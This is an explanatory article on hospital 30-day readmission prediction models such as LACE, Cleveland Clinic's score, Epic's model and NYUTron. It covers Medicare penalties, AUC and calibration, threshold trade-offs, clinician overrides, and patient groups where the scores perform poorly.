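# Hospital readmission prediction: unusual patients and when clinicians should override the model

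## What does a readmission model predict, and how is its score used?

A hospital readmission is a patient's return to inpatient care soon after discharge, usually within 30 days. Some readmissions are planned, such as for a second operation booked before the patient went home, while others are unplanned, for example because an infection sets in or the patient cannot manage the new medicines alone. Hospitals want to know before discharge who is likely to return unexpectedly, because they can offer extra help to only some patients. A readmission model is a formula or program that uses the patient's record to estimate the chance of an unplanned return within 30 days. This estimate is the readmission score, and a clinician then decides what, if anything, to do about it.

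*Prediction of 30-Day All-Cause Hospital Readmissions* (Ghosh, Khezrimotlagh and colleagues, 2026) cites 3.8 million readmissions in the United States in 2018, at an average cost of about $15,200 each.

### The 30-day rule and the Medicare penalty

American hospitals also have a direct financial reason to care about readmissions. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, pays less to hospitals whose patients return more often than expected. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, defines a readmission in its *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* as an unplanned admission within 30 days of discharge, to the same hospital or another acute care hospital, whatever the diagnosis on return. A patient treated for heart failure who comes back after a fall therefore counts. Ghosh and colleagues point out that this makes prediction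 hard, because a model has to detect general frailty, not just follow the course of one disease.

CMS has run the penalty programme since October 2012. It calculates an excess readmission ratio for each hospital, which is the hospital's predicted rate of unplanned readmission divided by the rate expected for patients like its own. It calculates separate ratios for heart attack, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, heart failure, pneumonia, coronary bypass surgery, and planned hip or knee replacement, then uses a weighted average of the results to set the hospital's payment cut. CMS caps the cut at 3 percent but applies it to the base payment for every traditional Medicare admission that year, including those for other conditions. The American Hospital Association (AHA) reports that CMS has also adopted a measure for sepsis, with an extra year before it affects payment.

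Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *Medicare penalizes more hospitals for readmissions*, counted 2,334 penalised hospitals for fiscal year 2027, or 80 percent, up from 78 percent the year before. These penalties are the first to count patients on Medicare Advantage, the private-plan version of Medicare. The typical payment cut is small, though. For fiscal 2026, Becker's Hospital Review, in *More hospitals to face higher readmission penalties in 2026*, put the cut below 1 percent for about 70 percent of hospitals.

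### From hand-added points to clinical notes

The oldest tools in common use can be calculated by hand. LACE, which Carl van Walraven and colleagues developed in Canada, is named for its four inputs: length of stay, acuity of the admission (whether it was an emergency), comorbidity (the patient's other illnesses, summed up in a standard index) and emergency department visits in the previous six months. Each input adds points, and the total is the score. The HOSPITAL score, which Jacques Donzé and colleagues published in 2013, works the same way with seven items: haemoglobin at discharge, sodium at discharge, discharge from a cancer service, any procedure during the stay, whether the admission was urgent, the number of admissions in the past year, and a stay of five days or more.

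Electronic records let hospitals use more inputs and spare staff the arithmetic. Cleveland Clinic, a large health system based in Ohio, built its own model in 2017, and Misra-Hebert, Felix and colleagues (2022), in *Implementation Experience with a 30-Day Hospital Readmission Risk Score*, describe it in unusual detail. The developers started from more than 200 candidate variables and kept 18. These include past admissions and emergency visits, chronic kidney and lung disease, the number of active medications, several blood results, insurance type, where the patient is going after discharge, and one item for a language barrier, poor health literacy or impaired cognition. The method is logistic regression, which has the form

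ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the chance of readmission, each x is an input, and each b is a weight that the developers estimated from the system's 2015 admissions. The software multiplies each input by its weight, adds the products and converts the result into a score from 0 to 100.

Many hospitals instead use a model that comes with their record system. The largest American vendor, Epic, supplies one for unplanned readmission. Epic has since developed a much larger kind of model, Comet, which Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) presented in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*. They trained it on the coded histories (diagnoses, prescriptions, laboratory results, visits) of 118 million patients to predict the next event. Given one patient's history, Comet generates many possible futures, event by event. The readmission estimate is the share of those futures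 that include a new hospital stay within 30 days.

Codes leave out much of what doctors and nurses write down. In *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) used the text of clinical notes instead. They first trained their model, NYUTron, to fill in hidden words in 7.25 million notes from NYU Langone Health in New York. They then trained it on discharge notes labeled with whether the patient came back within 30 days. NYU Langone Health's hospitals now use the model, according to its *Creating Foundational AI Models for the Health System*. The same group has since built a successor, Lang1, described in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Lang1 has up to 7 billion parameters, compared with NYUTron's 109 million, and was trained on a mix of clinical notes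 and a larger amount of internet text.

Not all of these models predict the outcome that Medicare penalises. The Cleveland data covered only returns to that system's own hospitals, so a patient readmitted elsewhere was counted as not readmitted. NYUTron's label covers any admission within 30 days, planned or not. When six physicians reviewed 100 returns that NYUTron had correctly predicted, they judged 61 to be unplanned. The model's average estimate of readmission risk was 32 percent for the unplanned returns and 82 percent for the planned ones, which the hospital already expected. Its overall accuracy therefore probably overstates how well it predicts the returns that anyone would want to prevent.

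### One score through a hospital stay

Cleveland Clinic's software gives patients a readmission score on the day they are admitted, even if some of their blood results are not back yet. It fills each gap with the average value for the whole patient population, or with the most common category if the input is not a number. When results are missing, the first score therefore partly reflects other patients' data. The software recalculates the score every day, replacing the filled-in values with actual results as they arrive.

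A patient's doctor can open a report with a line chart of the patient's daily scores and a list of the factors that raise or lower her risk. If her score rises from 34 on Monday to 42 on Wednesday, it passes the threshold of 40, and a red banner on her record marks her as high risk. The last score is from the day of discharge, though staff may still change an input after that, such as whether she goes home or to a nursing facility.

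Hospitals respond to the banner in different ways. At Cleveland Clinic, a high score is one criterion for offering extra care after discharge, including a programme of home visits. Other common responses are a follow-up call, an early clinic appointment and a review of the patient's medicines. Ghosh and colleagues list steps staff can take before the patient leaves the ward, such as a consultation with a specialist pharmacist or a social worker. In their paper on NYUTron, Jiang and colleagues suggest a follow-up call for low-risk patients and taking care not to discharge high-risk patients too early. Trials of score-guided care test whether such measures keep patients out of hospital.

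Some of these steps are possible only if the score comes early enough. The information that makes a prediction more accurate often arrives last, in the discharge summary and the final billing codes. NYUTron runs on the discharge note when the physician signs it, which leaves time for a phone call or an appointment but is late to arrange two more days in the hospital. LACE has a milder version of this problem because it uses the length of stay, which isn't known until the stay ends. A daily score like Cleveland's is available to staff from the start, but it is partly guesswork in the first days.

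### What the accuracy figures mean

Researchers usually report how well a model ranks patients. The standard measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which some papers call the c-statistic. It is the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen patient who was readmitted a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who was not. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect ranking yields 1.0. Misra-Hebert and colleagues found an AUC of 0.69 for the Cleveland score across 600,872 discharges between 2017 and 2020, though the figure varied by diagnosis.

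Clinicians need a score to be well calibrated as well as good at ranking patients. Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 patients with a score of 20 percent will return. The AUC doesn't measure this, because halving every score would leave the order of the patients, and therefore the AUC, unchanged but make the scores badly wrong. The Cleveland score was close on average, with a mean of 18.2 against an observed readmission rate of 15.9 percent. But patients with high scores, who are the ones with the red banner, returned less often than their scores implied.

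The banner depends on a threshold score, at or above which the hospital labels a patient high risk. Cleveland Clinic chose 40 to pick out the 5 percent of patients with the highest scores, partly because its staff could feasibly help that many. In the 2016 data that the developers used to check the model, this threshold had a sensitivity of 16 percent and a specificity of 97 percent. The table applies those figures to 1,000 discharges with about 170 readmissions, which is roughly the rate in the 2016 data.

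| | Returned within 30 days | Did not return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 40 or more | 27 | 25 | 52 |
| Score below 40 | 143 | 805 | 948 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of returning patients whom the threshold flags, here 27 of 170. Specificity is the share of non-returning patients whom it does not flag, here 805 of 830. A clinician looking at a banner needs the positive predictive value instead, which is the share of flagged patients who return, here 27 of 52, or 52 percent. The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who do not return, here 805 of 948, or 85 percent.

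Of all these patients, 83 percent will not return, compared with 85 percent of those who score below 40. Clinicians therefore learn very little about a patient from the absence of a banner. The 143 people who return without a banner outnumber those who return with one by five to one.

A lower threshold catches more of the patients who will return, but also labels more people who would have stayed at home. NYUTron's trial from January to April 2022 is an example of a low threshold. Of 29,286 discharges, 3,271 led to a return, and the model predicted 2,692 of these, a sensitivity of 82 percent. Its positive predictive value was only 21 percent, so it labelled about 13,100 patients, or 45 percent of everyone discharged. A hospital might manage an automated call to that many people, but it could hardly send a nurse to each of their homes. The threshold therefore reflects how much help the hospital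 can give as well as how good the model is, and if two hospitals use different thresholds, it is hard to tell from their sensitivity figures which has the better model.

### How accurate the models are now

The hand-calculated scores are only modestly accurate, with published AUCs of 0.69 for LACE and 0.65 for HOSPITAL. Cleveland's developers compared these values with their own model's AUC of 0.72 in the 2016 data. In daily use, the Cleveland model's AUC was 0.69, as noted above.

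Epic's readmission model does about as well. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026), by researchers at Northwell Health, a health system in New York, combined independent tests of Epic's prediction tools. According to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, the review covered 22 studies of several tools, with 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. The readmission model's pooled AUC was 0.70, below the confidence interval Epic had reported for it. An Epic spokesperson replied that the studies largely tested first-generation models, that some current models can be customised to a site, and that the company already advises customers to validate locally. These points have some merit, but the spokesperson's evidence was a new validation of the sepsis model, with no new figure for readmission.

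*External validation of EPIC's Risk of Unplanned Readmission model* (Hwang, Schuepfer and colleagues, 2021) compared Epic's model with two other models on more than 23,000 records from a hospital in Lucerne, Switzerland. Epic's model had an AUC of 0.69. LACE+, an extended version of LACE, and SQLape, a Swiss quality indicator, each had an AUC of about 0.70, and the margins of error overlap.

Reported figures are higher for the newer models, at least on some data. Two 2026 papers are also relevant, alongside the work on NYUTron, Lang1 and Comet. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* tests whether a language model predicts as well after software has removed redundant text from the notes. *Knowledge-Enriched Structured EHR Features for 30-Day Hospital Readmission Prediction on MIMIC-IV* uses only coded data enriched with medical reference knowledge, without notes. MIMIC is a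 research collection of records from a Boston hospital.

| Model and source | Input | Test data | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYUTron, Jiang and colleagues | Notes | NYU Langone, 2022 | 0.79 |
| Lang1, Jiang and colleagues | Notes | NYU Langone | 0.77 |
| Lang1, trained for the task at NYU | Notes | MIMIC-III | 0.66 |
| Lang1, trained for the task on MIMIC-III | Notes | MIMIC-III | 0.68 |
| Comet, Waxler and colleagues | Coded events | 10,000 patients in Epic's pooled records | 0.77 |
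| *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* | Notes | "Inpatient-SHC" dataset | 0.80 |
| The same study | Notes | MIMIC-III | 0.71 |
| *Knowledge-Enriched Structured EHR Features for 30-Day Hospital Readmission Prediction on MIMIC-IV* | Coded data | MIMIC-IV | 0.74 |

Much of the spread in the table comes from differences in the patients and in how each team defined a readmission, so the table is not a reliable ranking of models. Lang1 drops by about ten points between New York and Boston. Training it on Boston's own data recovers only about one of them, so most of the gap seems to come from how hard the Boston patients are to predict. NYU's data look comparatively easy. In the NYUTron study, a standard machine-learning method given only the LACE inputs had an AUC only about five points below NYUTron's, which is better than most results for Epic's model, even though Epic's model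 uses far more information.

The fairest comparisons therefore run two methods on the same patients. In such comparisons, NYUTron gained its five points over the LACE inputs, and Comet reached 0.77 while the best model built specifically for the task reached 0.72. Both gains exceed the average of 0.03 that Ghosh and colleagues cite from an earlier meta-analysis of machine learning against traditional methods. Notes may not be essential to such gains, since Comet and the MIMIC-IV model don't use them. The evidence so far doesn't support using a general-purpose chatbot instead. Jiang and colleagues found that, without task-specific training, general models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 reached at most 0.72 on readmission and three other hospital tasks. Stronger general models have appeared since then.

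Even a model with a C-statistic of 0.80 will, in one out of five pairs, score the patient who is not readmitted higher than the patient who is. Clinicians who use these scores will regularly see patients whose scores are misleading, and some clinicians will notice the problem.

### Disagreeing with a score and overriding it

A score becomes a recommendation only when the hospital attaches a threshold and an action to it, such as offering home visits to patients who score 40 or more. An override is a clinician's decision to act against that recommendation. An upward override adds support for a patient below the threshold, and a downward override withholds it from a patient at or above the threshold.

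Disagreeing with the score is different from overriding the recommendation, and a clinician can do either without the other. A nurse may think that 42 is too high for the woman with pneumonia, since her daughter has just moved in with her, but still follow the recommendation and book the home visit because it does no harm. A doctor may accept the 42 but override the recommendation and cancel the visit, because the patient is going to a nursing facility where staff will see her every day. An override can also add care. A patient with a believable score of 25 may get a pharmacist's visit because her one obvious problem is a confusing set of new tablets, which a pharmacist can sort out.

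Cleveland Clinic deliberately lets clinicians and nurse care coordinators refer a patient to the follow-up programmes whatever the score. Misra-Hebert and colleagues see this as a partial safeguard against the score's errors. They could not establish how the score and its list of risk factors affected what clinicians did at discharge.

The 1,000 discharges in the Cleveland example give a baseline for both kinds of override. If a clinician cancelled support for labelled patients at random, slightly more than half of those who lost it would go on to return to hospital. Adding support for unlabelled patients at random would reach about one patient in seven who would otherwise return. To do better than these rates, the clinician needs some reason to believe that a patient differs from others with a similar score.

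## Which patients are unusual to a readmission model, and how much worse does it do on them?

A model with an overall AUC of 0.70 does hardly better than guessing in some groups of patients, while in others its AUC may exceed 0.80. A patient is unusual if the model's score is less reliable for them than its average accuracy suggests. Patients can be unusual for five reasons, which have different remedies. For example, more data may help with a rare disease, but not with a fact that nobody records.

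### Five causes of an unreliable score

A patient may be unusual to a model because its developers had too few similar patients. One example is a 24-year-old man who goes home after surgery for a congenital heart defect. Congenital anomalies are the main diagnosis in about 1 in 200 discharges at Cleveland Clinic. According to *Early Prediction of Unplanned 30-Day Hospital Readmission*, LACE was developed on only 4,812 patients and the HOSPITAL score on 9,212. If congenital anomalies were as common among the LACE patients as in Cleveland, its developers had about 23 such patients, of whom two or three were readmitted. Larger datasets only partly solve this problem. In *Heterogeneous readmission prediction with hierarchical effect decomposition and regularization*, Jiang, Huo and colleagues (2026) started with 67,804 hospital stays of Medicare patients in some 736 billing categories, or about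 92 stays per category. With 7,350 variables per stay, nobody could reliably estimate separate weights for most of those categories, so the young man's score depends on weights fitted mostly to other kinds of patients.

Developers sometimes exclude a whole group of patients on purpose. Cleveland Clinic's team excluded oncology and labour and delivery because of what Misra-Hebert and colleagues call their "unique context", and the later evaluation excluded them too. If a hospital still showed a score for a woman going home with high blood pressure after a caesarean, her doctor could not judge from the published results how far to trust it.

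*Fair and robust early readmission risk prediction from electronic health records* reports an extreme version of this, in which researchers trained models on one racial group and tested them on others. Five existing methods trained only on Asian patients had AUCs of 0.34 to 0.40 on the other groups, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Unfamiliar patients should push an AUC towards 0.5, not below it, so something else about the data or the test probably lowered these AUCs. They are therefore a poor guide to how much worse a model usually does on a group left out of its training data.

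A patient with a common illness can also be unusual to a model if her record is nearly empty. Imagine a 70-year-old woman who catches pneumonia while visiting Ohio. She has been in hospital four times this year, always in another state, but Cleveland's software counts only admissions to its own hospitals, so it enters a zero. If her albumin result is missing too, the software fills in an average, which makes her look more like a typical patient however ill she is. The zero is worse because it looks like a real observation. Jiang, Huo and colleagues also fill gaps with typical values, but they add a marker for each missing item so that their model can give a missing result its own weight.

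Patients and their care change after a model is built. A man who came to a Cleveland hospital with COVID-19 in April 2020 got a score from a model fitted to 2015 admissions, before the disease existed. Smaller changes also make a model outdated. If a hospital starts sending heart failure patients home after two days instead of five, a short stay no longer suggests a mild illness.

The last cause is a decisive fact missing from the patient's recorded data, which writers on clinical judgement call a "broken leg". For example, as an 80-year-old man with heart failure is about to go home, a nurse learns that his wife, who used to sort his tablets, died last week. His recorded data may be entirely typical, so comparing them with the training data would not single him out. *Thirty-Day Readmission Risk Stratification at Hospital Discharge* (Po, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists several things that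 nurses may write in notes and assessments but that administrative data lack, including the patient's daily functioning, the capacity of any caregiver at home, and the patient's ability to manage his or her own illness.

Measures that seem important may add little to a model's predictions. In *Effects of the National Institutes of Health Stroke Scale*, researchers gave a model two more measures for stroke patients, initial stroke severity and disability at discharge. The model did not improve, perhaps because its other inputs already reflected how ill the patients were.

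### Surprising outcomes in ordinary patients

Most predictions that look wrong have none of these causes. For example, a 68-year-old woman with bronchitis and mild kidney disease has a score of 20 percent and returns after twelve days. The score was correct whether or not she came back, because 20 of every 100 patients like her do. On the day of discharge, there may have been nothing to distinguish her from the other 80.

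Such patients are common on general wards. In *Performance of Machine Learning Models in Predicting 30-Day General Medicine Readmissions*, an Australian study, 19.1 percent of general medical patients were readmitted within 30 days, and every method predicted readmission with only modest accuracy. Random forests and XGBoost, two flexible machine-learning methods, did worse than plain logistic regression. If more complicated patterns in the data distinguished the patients who returned, the flexible methods would probably have found some of them.

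A single surprising outcome is therefore no evidence that a patient was unusual. Showing that requires either a reason known beforehand or the outcomes of many similar patients. The studies below report outcomes for groups of similar patients.

### Cleveland Clinic's score by diagnosis

Misra-Hebert and colleagues reported an overall AUC of 0.6875 for the Cleveland score across 321,470 patients from 11 hospitals. The AUC differed little between hospitals, from 0.676 to 0.702, or between medical patients (0.692) and surgical patients (0.680). It differed much more by diagnosis. Four of the 17 diagnosis groups had an AUC below 0.65, and the lowest was 0.5403, for congenital anomalies.

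The published 95 percent intervals for these figures look odd, because they are about equally wide for groups of very different sizes. A standard check is the formula that Hanley and McNeil published in 1982 for the standard error (SE) of an AUC:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₂ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₂)

Here A is the AUC, n₁ is the number of patients who returned and n₂ is the number who did not. Q₁ = A/(2 − A) approximates the chance that two randomly chosen patients who returned both rank above one who did not. Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) approximates the chance that one patient who returned ranks above two who did not. For congenital anomalies, with 288 returns and 2,585 non-returns, the standard error is about 0.018. This gives an interval from about 0.50 to 0.58, which is twice as wide as the published one.

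| Main diagnosis | Discharges | Returned | AUC | Published interval | Recalculated interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congenital anomalies | 2,873 | 288 (10.0%) | 0.540 | 0.524–0.558 | 0.505–0.576 |
| Neoplasms | 3,973 | 457 (11.5%) | 0.615 | 0.600–0.629 | 0.587–0.644 |
| COVID-19 | 2,123 | 306 (14.4%) | 0.639 | 0.625–0.651 | 0.603–0.674 |
| Infectious and parasitic diseases | 29,738 | 5,955 (20.0%) | 0.640 | 0.629–0.651 | 0.632–0.648 |
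| All discharges | 600,872 | 95,497 (15.9%) | 0.688 | 0.676–0.700 | 0.686–0.689 |

The published interval for all discharges is about six times too wide, while those for the small groups are too narrow. This would happen if the researchers had drawn resamples of similar size for every group, though the paper does not say they did. The recalculated intervals are also slightly too narrow, because the formula treats every discharge as independent and many patients had several. *Common sampling and modeling approaches to analyzing readmission risk that ignore clustering*, which analyzed 17,801 discharges of Boston patients with diabetes, warns that ignoring repeat discharges gives misleading results. The AUCs for all four groups are still clearly below the overall AUC. For congenital anomalies, the data are compatible with the model having no ability to rank patients by risk.

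Rarity alone does not explain the pattern. Infections were a common diagnosis, with ten times as many discharges as congenital anomalies, yet the model still did poorly at ranking these patients by readmission risk. The category for unclassified diagnoses had the highest AUC, 0.713, even though it had only 3,782 discharges, about as few as the neoplasm group. *EHR2Path* (2025) reports broadly similar performance for patients with rare and common conditions, though its model predicts events such as emergency admission, not 30-day readmission.

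The result for the neoplasm group may partly reflect the decision to leave oncology out. These patients had a tumour as their main diagnosis but were not under a cancer specialist. The paper's text calls their neoplasms benign, though its table does not. They are the remainder of a larger group that the developers never used. COVID-19 is the clearest case of change since training, but it lowered AUC by only about five points. Older age, past admissions and poor blood results presumably still indicated frailty in patients with the new disease.

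### Equal ranking, unequal calibration

The Cleveland score ranked patients about equally well in every racial and ethnic category, with an AUC above 0.65 in each. Black patients were readmitted after 19.0 percent of discharges and White patients after 15.5 percent. The score's calibration was less even than its ranking. Among patients with high scores, it overestimated risk for White patients and those whose race was unknown, compared with Black and multiracial patients.

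If a White patient and a Black patient each score 42, both get the red banner, but the Black patient is more likely to be readmitted. A Black patient who scores 38 gets no banner, although her risk may be as high as the White patient's. Misra-Hebert and colleagues acknowledge that the hospital could end up offering its programmes to people at lower risk.

Hospital E, one of the 11 hospitals, had a similar problem. The score's AUC there was 0.691, slightly above average, so a manager who looked only at the AUC would have missed that the score overestimated risk across the hospital's whole range of patients. Only 12.6 percent of its discharges led to a return, the lowest rate in the system.

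### What a low AUC within a narrow group means

A model can also have a poor AUC when its scores are accurate. Suppose 500 patients each have a true readmission risk of 10 percent, another 500 each have a true risk of 30 percent, and a model scores them all correctly. Within either group the scores are all equal, so the AUC is 0.5. Across all 1,000 patients it is 0.66, because most of the patients who are readmitted come from the higher-risk group. The AUC rises because risk varies more among the combined patients, not because the model has changed.

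The AUC therefore tends to be lower in a group of similar patients. A low AUC may mean that the patients have nearly the same risk, which leaves little to rank, or that their risks differ and the model misses the difference. The AUC can't distinguish these cases. Calibration helps narrow the possibilities because it at least shows whether the group's scores are about right on average.

For the congenital patients in Cleveland, the Brier score gives a rough answer. It is the average squared difference between the predicted chance of readmission and the outcome, counted as 1 for a return and 0 otherwise. If a model gave every patient the group's true average p, its Brier score would be p(1 − p), which here is 0.100 × 0.900 = 0.09. The actual score was also 0.09, so the model did about as well as predicting 10 percent for everyone. Because the Brier score is rounded, the predictions could still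 have been off by up to about seven percentage points, which matters when the average risk is 10 percent. They were probably not wildly wrong, but they gave a clinician almost no help in choosing between two such patients.

A good overall AUC can come largely from differences between groups, as it did in Po and colleagues' study of a hospital in Taiwan. They built a model on discharges from 2017 and tested it on 21,081 from 2018, with an AUC of 0.816. The main diagnosis accounted for 84.6 percent of the model's feature importance, and a single category, for planned admissions or discharges, accounted for 62.5 percent. Of the patients in that category, 74 percent came back within 30 days, many of them presumably on schedule. Within single diagnoses, the AUCs were mostly modest. When the researchers removed the planned category and rebuilt the model, the overall AUC fell to 0.726.

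The same model had an AUC of 0.825 for patients going home and 0.539 for those going to a facility such as a nursing home. Patients in facilities may have risks similar to one another, or their risk may depend on the quality of the facility, which was not among the inputs. The model ranked these patients little better than chance, and it is hard to say more without knowing how well its scores were calibrated for them.

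### Epic's model in dialysis patients and patients on home antibiotics

Patients on dialysis return to hospital unusually often. Gallagher, Zhao and Goldstein (2022), in *A Readmission Risk Model for Hospitalized Patients Receiving Dialysis*, tested the first version of Epic's model at Duke University Health System in North Carolina. They compared 6,714 patients on dialysis with 162,308 others, all discharged between May 2017 and April 2021.

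| | On dialysis | Not on dialysis |
|---|---|---|
| Returned within 30 days | 25% | 11% |
| Median of each patient's highest score | 26 | 13 |
| AUC | 0.681 | 0.705 |
| Sensitivity | 71% | 32% |
| Specificity | 52% | 88% |
| Positive predictive value | 33% | 27% |

The difference in AUC is small, though larger than chance would explain. Gallagher and colleagues conclude that the score is in fact more useful for dialysis patients, because the high-risk label catches 71 percent of those who return and is right more often than it is for other patients. That is true for a hospital dividing its help among all its patients. But the figures imply that about 54 percent of dialysis patients carry the label, compared with about 14 percent of other patients, so it is of limited use to a kidney ward that can visit only some of its patients. The label raises a dialysis patient's estimated risk from 25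 to 33 percent, while it raises another patient's from 11 to 27 percent.

Duke researchers also tested the model on 467 patients discharged with a course of intravenous antibiotics between July 2019 and February 2020. Of these, 94 (20 percent) had an unplanned return. The model did about as well as chance at distinguishing patients who would return from those who wouldn't, with an AUC of 0.51 (confidence interval 0.45 to 0.58). Its calibration was also poor, so similar risks among these patients can't fully explain its poor performance.

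The reasons patients returned suggest that the model lacked information about their infection and its treatment. The researchers attributed 56 of the 94 returns to the antibiotic treatment, including 30 where the problem was the infection and 17 where it was a side effect of the drug. Epic's model uses age, diagnoses, blood results, medicines and past use of hospitals, which reflect general frailty better than the chance that a bone infection will resist treatment. When the researchers added age, use of the antibiotic vancomycin, a history of injecting drugs, and whether the patient was treated at home or in a nursing facility, the AUC rose only to about 0.55, so these factors didn't explain much of the difference in outcomes either.

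The sample was small, and the study excluded transplant and dialysis patients, so the result applies to a fairly narrow group. It still shows that a model's average performance can be a poor guide to its performance in a particular group. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* included this study in its pooled AUC of 0.70 for Epic's model. The review's heterogeneity index was 93.6 percent, which means that chance explains very little of the variation between the pooled results.

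### A language model across four hospitals

Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2024) studied the same question in *Generalization in Healthcare AI*. They fine-tuned NYUTron to predict readmission from the note a doctor writes on admission, and called the resulting model ClinicLLM. They trained it on 161,773 notes from four hospitals in one system and tested it on new patients from the second half of 2021. Its overall AUC was 0.736.

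They also report the expected calibration error (ECE). This is the gap between the average score and the actual readmission rate in each band of patients with similar scores, averaged across bands. An ECE of 0.20 means that the gap was 20 percentage points on average.

| Group | Returned | AUC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 14.8% | 0.746 | 0.21 |
| Hospital 2 | 13.7% | 0.730 | 0.22 |
| Hospital 3 | 9.7% | 0.699 | 0.27 |
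| Hospital 4 | 14.4% | 0.512 | 0.42 |
| Age 18–35 | 8.5% | 0.808 | 0.26 |
| Age 35–60 | 11.3% | 0.747 | 0.21 |
| Over 60 | 20.0% | 0.648 | 0.22 |
| Private insurance | 11.2% | 0.764 | 0.22 |
| Government insurance | 20.3% | 0.652 | 0.22 |
| Self-pay | 6.3% | 0.778 | 0.38 |
| Low comorbidity | 9.4% | 0.748 | 0.25 |
| Moderate comorbidity | 20.3% | 0.669 | 0.22 |
| High comorbidity | 27.1% | 0.614 | 0.20 |
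| Severe comorbidity | 33.0% | 0.581 | 0.19 |

As comorbidity rises from low to severe, the AUC falls by 17 points, but calibration gets slightly better. Almost all very sick patients have the features that mark someone as high risk, so those features no longer distinguish the patients who will be readmitted from those who won't. The same may be true of the over-60s. They supplied about half of the training notes, so a lack of examples can't explain their low AUC. The result for government insurance probably reflects age too, since that category includes Medicare.

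At Hospital 4, by contrast, both AUC and calibration were poor. Only about 14 percent of its patients returned, so the average error of 42 points must come mostly from overestimates. A nurse there would have seen high risk scores that had almost no relation to who came back. Among insurance groups, the model was best at ranking patients who paid for themselves, as measured by AUC, but its risk estimates for them had the second-worst calibration in the table.

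Rahman and colleagues link Hospital 4's result to its small share of the training data, 3,451 notes. That can't fully explain it, because Hospital 4 had an AUC of 0.709 on a random test set from the same years as the training data. The AUC fell to 0.512 on later notes from new patients. Some change at the hospital in 2021 may have caused the drop. The random test may also have been too easy, because it could include other notes from patients in the training set. Chance probably explains only a little of the drop. If Hospital 4 had the same share of the test notes as of the training notes, it had about 440, and the interval around 0.512 would run from roughly 0.43 to 0.59.

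ClinicLLM was poorly calibrated everywhere in this study. Even at Hospital 1, its calibration error was 21 points, larger than the hospital's readmission rate of under 15 percent. Its uncorrected scores are therefore too inaccurate to read as percentages.

### Age, race and missing history in newer studies

Research from 2026 partly confirms the pattern for age. *Knowledge-Enriched Structured EHR Features for 30-Day Hospital Readmission Prediction on MIMIC-IV* reports an AUC that falls with each age band, from 0.79 for patients under 40 to 0.67 for those aged 85 and over. In Po and colleagues' study, the AUC was 0.861 for patients under 65 and 0.751 for those aged 65 and over.

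*An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) seems to contradict this. Its model, also developed on MIMIC-IV, had an AUC of 0.685 for the youngest patients and 0.697 for the oldest. But its overall AUC was lower, at 0.689. The two models differ by only three points for the oldest patients and by about ten for the youngest. The better model's advantage is therefore mainly in younger patients, and similar AUCs across age groups can mean that a model predicts poorly for all of them.

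Neither MIMIC-IV model did worse for racial minorities. In the first, the AUC was 0.727 for White patients, 0.753 for Black patients and 0.773 for Hispanic patients. In the second, the AUCs for all groups were within about a point. ClinicLLM's AUC was also similar for White and Black patients, at 0.727 and 0.717. Its AUC was only 0.578 for Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander patients, who had just 704 notes in the training data, but this estimate is very uncertain because there were so few patients. As in Cleveland, similar AUCs do not rule out unequal calibration.

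The evidence on patients with little or no recorded history is thinner. Past admissions are among the most informative inputs, so a model without them loses much of the information it could have used. In Cleveland, patients who returned had averaged 2.6 earlier admissions, compared with 1.0 for the others. *Leveraging nonlinear relationships and interactions to improve 30-day pneumonia readmission machine learning* describes 2,752 pneumonia patients, of whom 271 came back with pneumonia. The two groups hardly differed in age, sex and most other characteristics, but 24.7 percent of those who returned had an earlier inpatient stay on record, compared with 10.4 percent of the rest.

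However, more history evidently does not guarantee better predictions. In *Trajectory-Aware Clinical Risk Prediction via Severity-Grounded Knowledge Graphs and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), most of the comparison models did much worse as the number of recorded visits rose from one to five. Part of the decline may come from a different mix of patients, because the study used macro F1, which depends on the threshold and on how many patients return.

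The number of medical codes in a patient's record may matter more than the number of visits. *User-Adaptive Meta-Learning for Cold-Start Medication Recommendation with Uncertainty Filtering* (2026) reports that software for suggesting medicines, a different task, made worse predictions for patients with few recorded codes, however many visits they had made. If that holds for readmission, one long, well-documented stay could help the model more than several brief ones.

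### Separate models for distinct groups

One possible fix is to build a separate model for each group. Denise Goodman and colleagues did this at a children's hospital, with one model for children with no admission in the past six months, one for children with a recent admission, and one for infants under six months. Carroll, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of 30-Day Pediatric Hospital Readmission Risk Prediction Models*, tested all three at that hospital and 47 others, on 851,499 discharges from 2019.

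| Model | Returned (47 other hospitals) | AUC at original hospital, 2016–2018 | AUC at original hospital, 2019 | Median AUC at 47 other hospitals (range) | Hospitals with adequate calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recent admission | 5.9% | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.64 (0.60–0.68) | 9 of 47 |
| Recent admission | 30.1% | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.73 (0.64–0.80) | 3 of 47 |
| Young infants | 7.6% | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.65 (0.53–0.74) | 9 of 47 |

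All three models lost 11 or 12 points within a year at the hospital where they were developed. Much of this loss probably arose because the 2016–2018 figures come from the same discharges that the researchers used to fit the models, and models nearly always perform better on the data they were fitted to. Carroll and colleagues suggest changes in circulating viruses, among other reasons. But if a single year had changed so much, it would be surprising that the models lost almost nothing more on average at 47 other hospitals.

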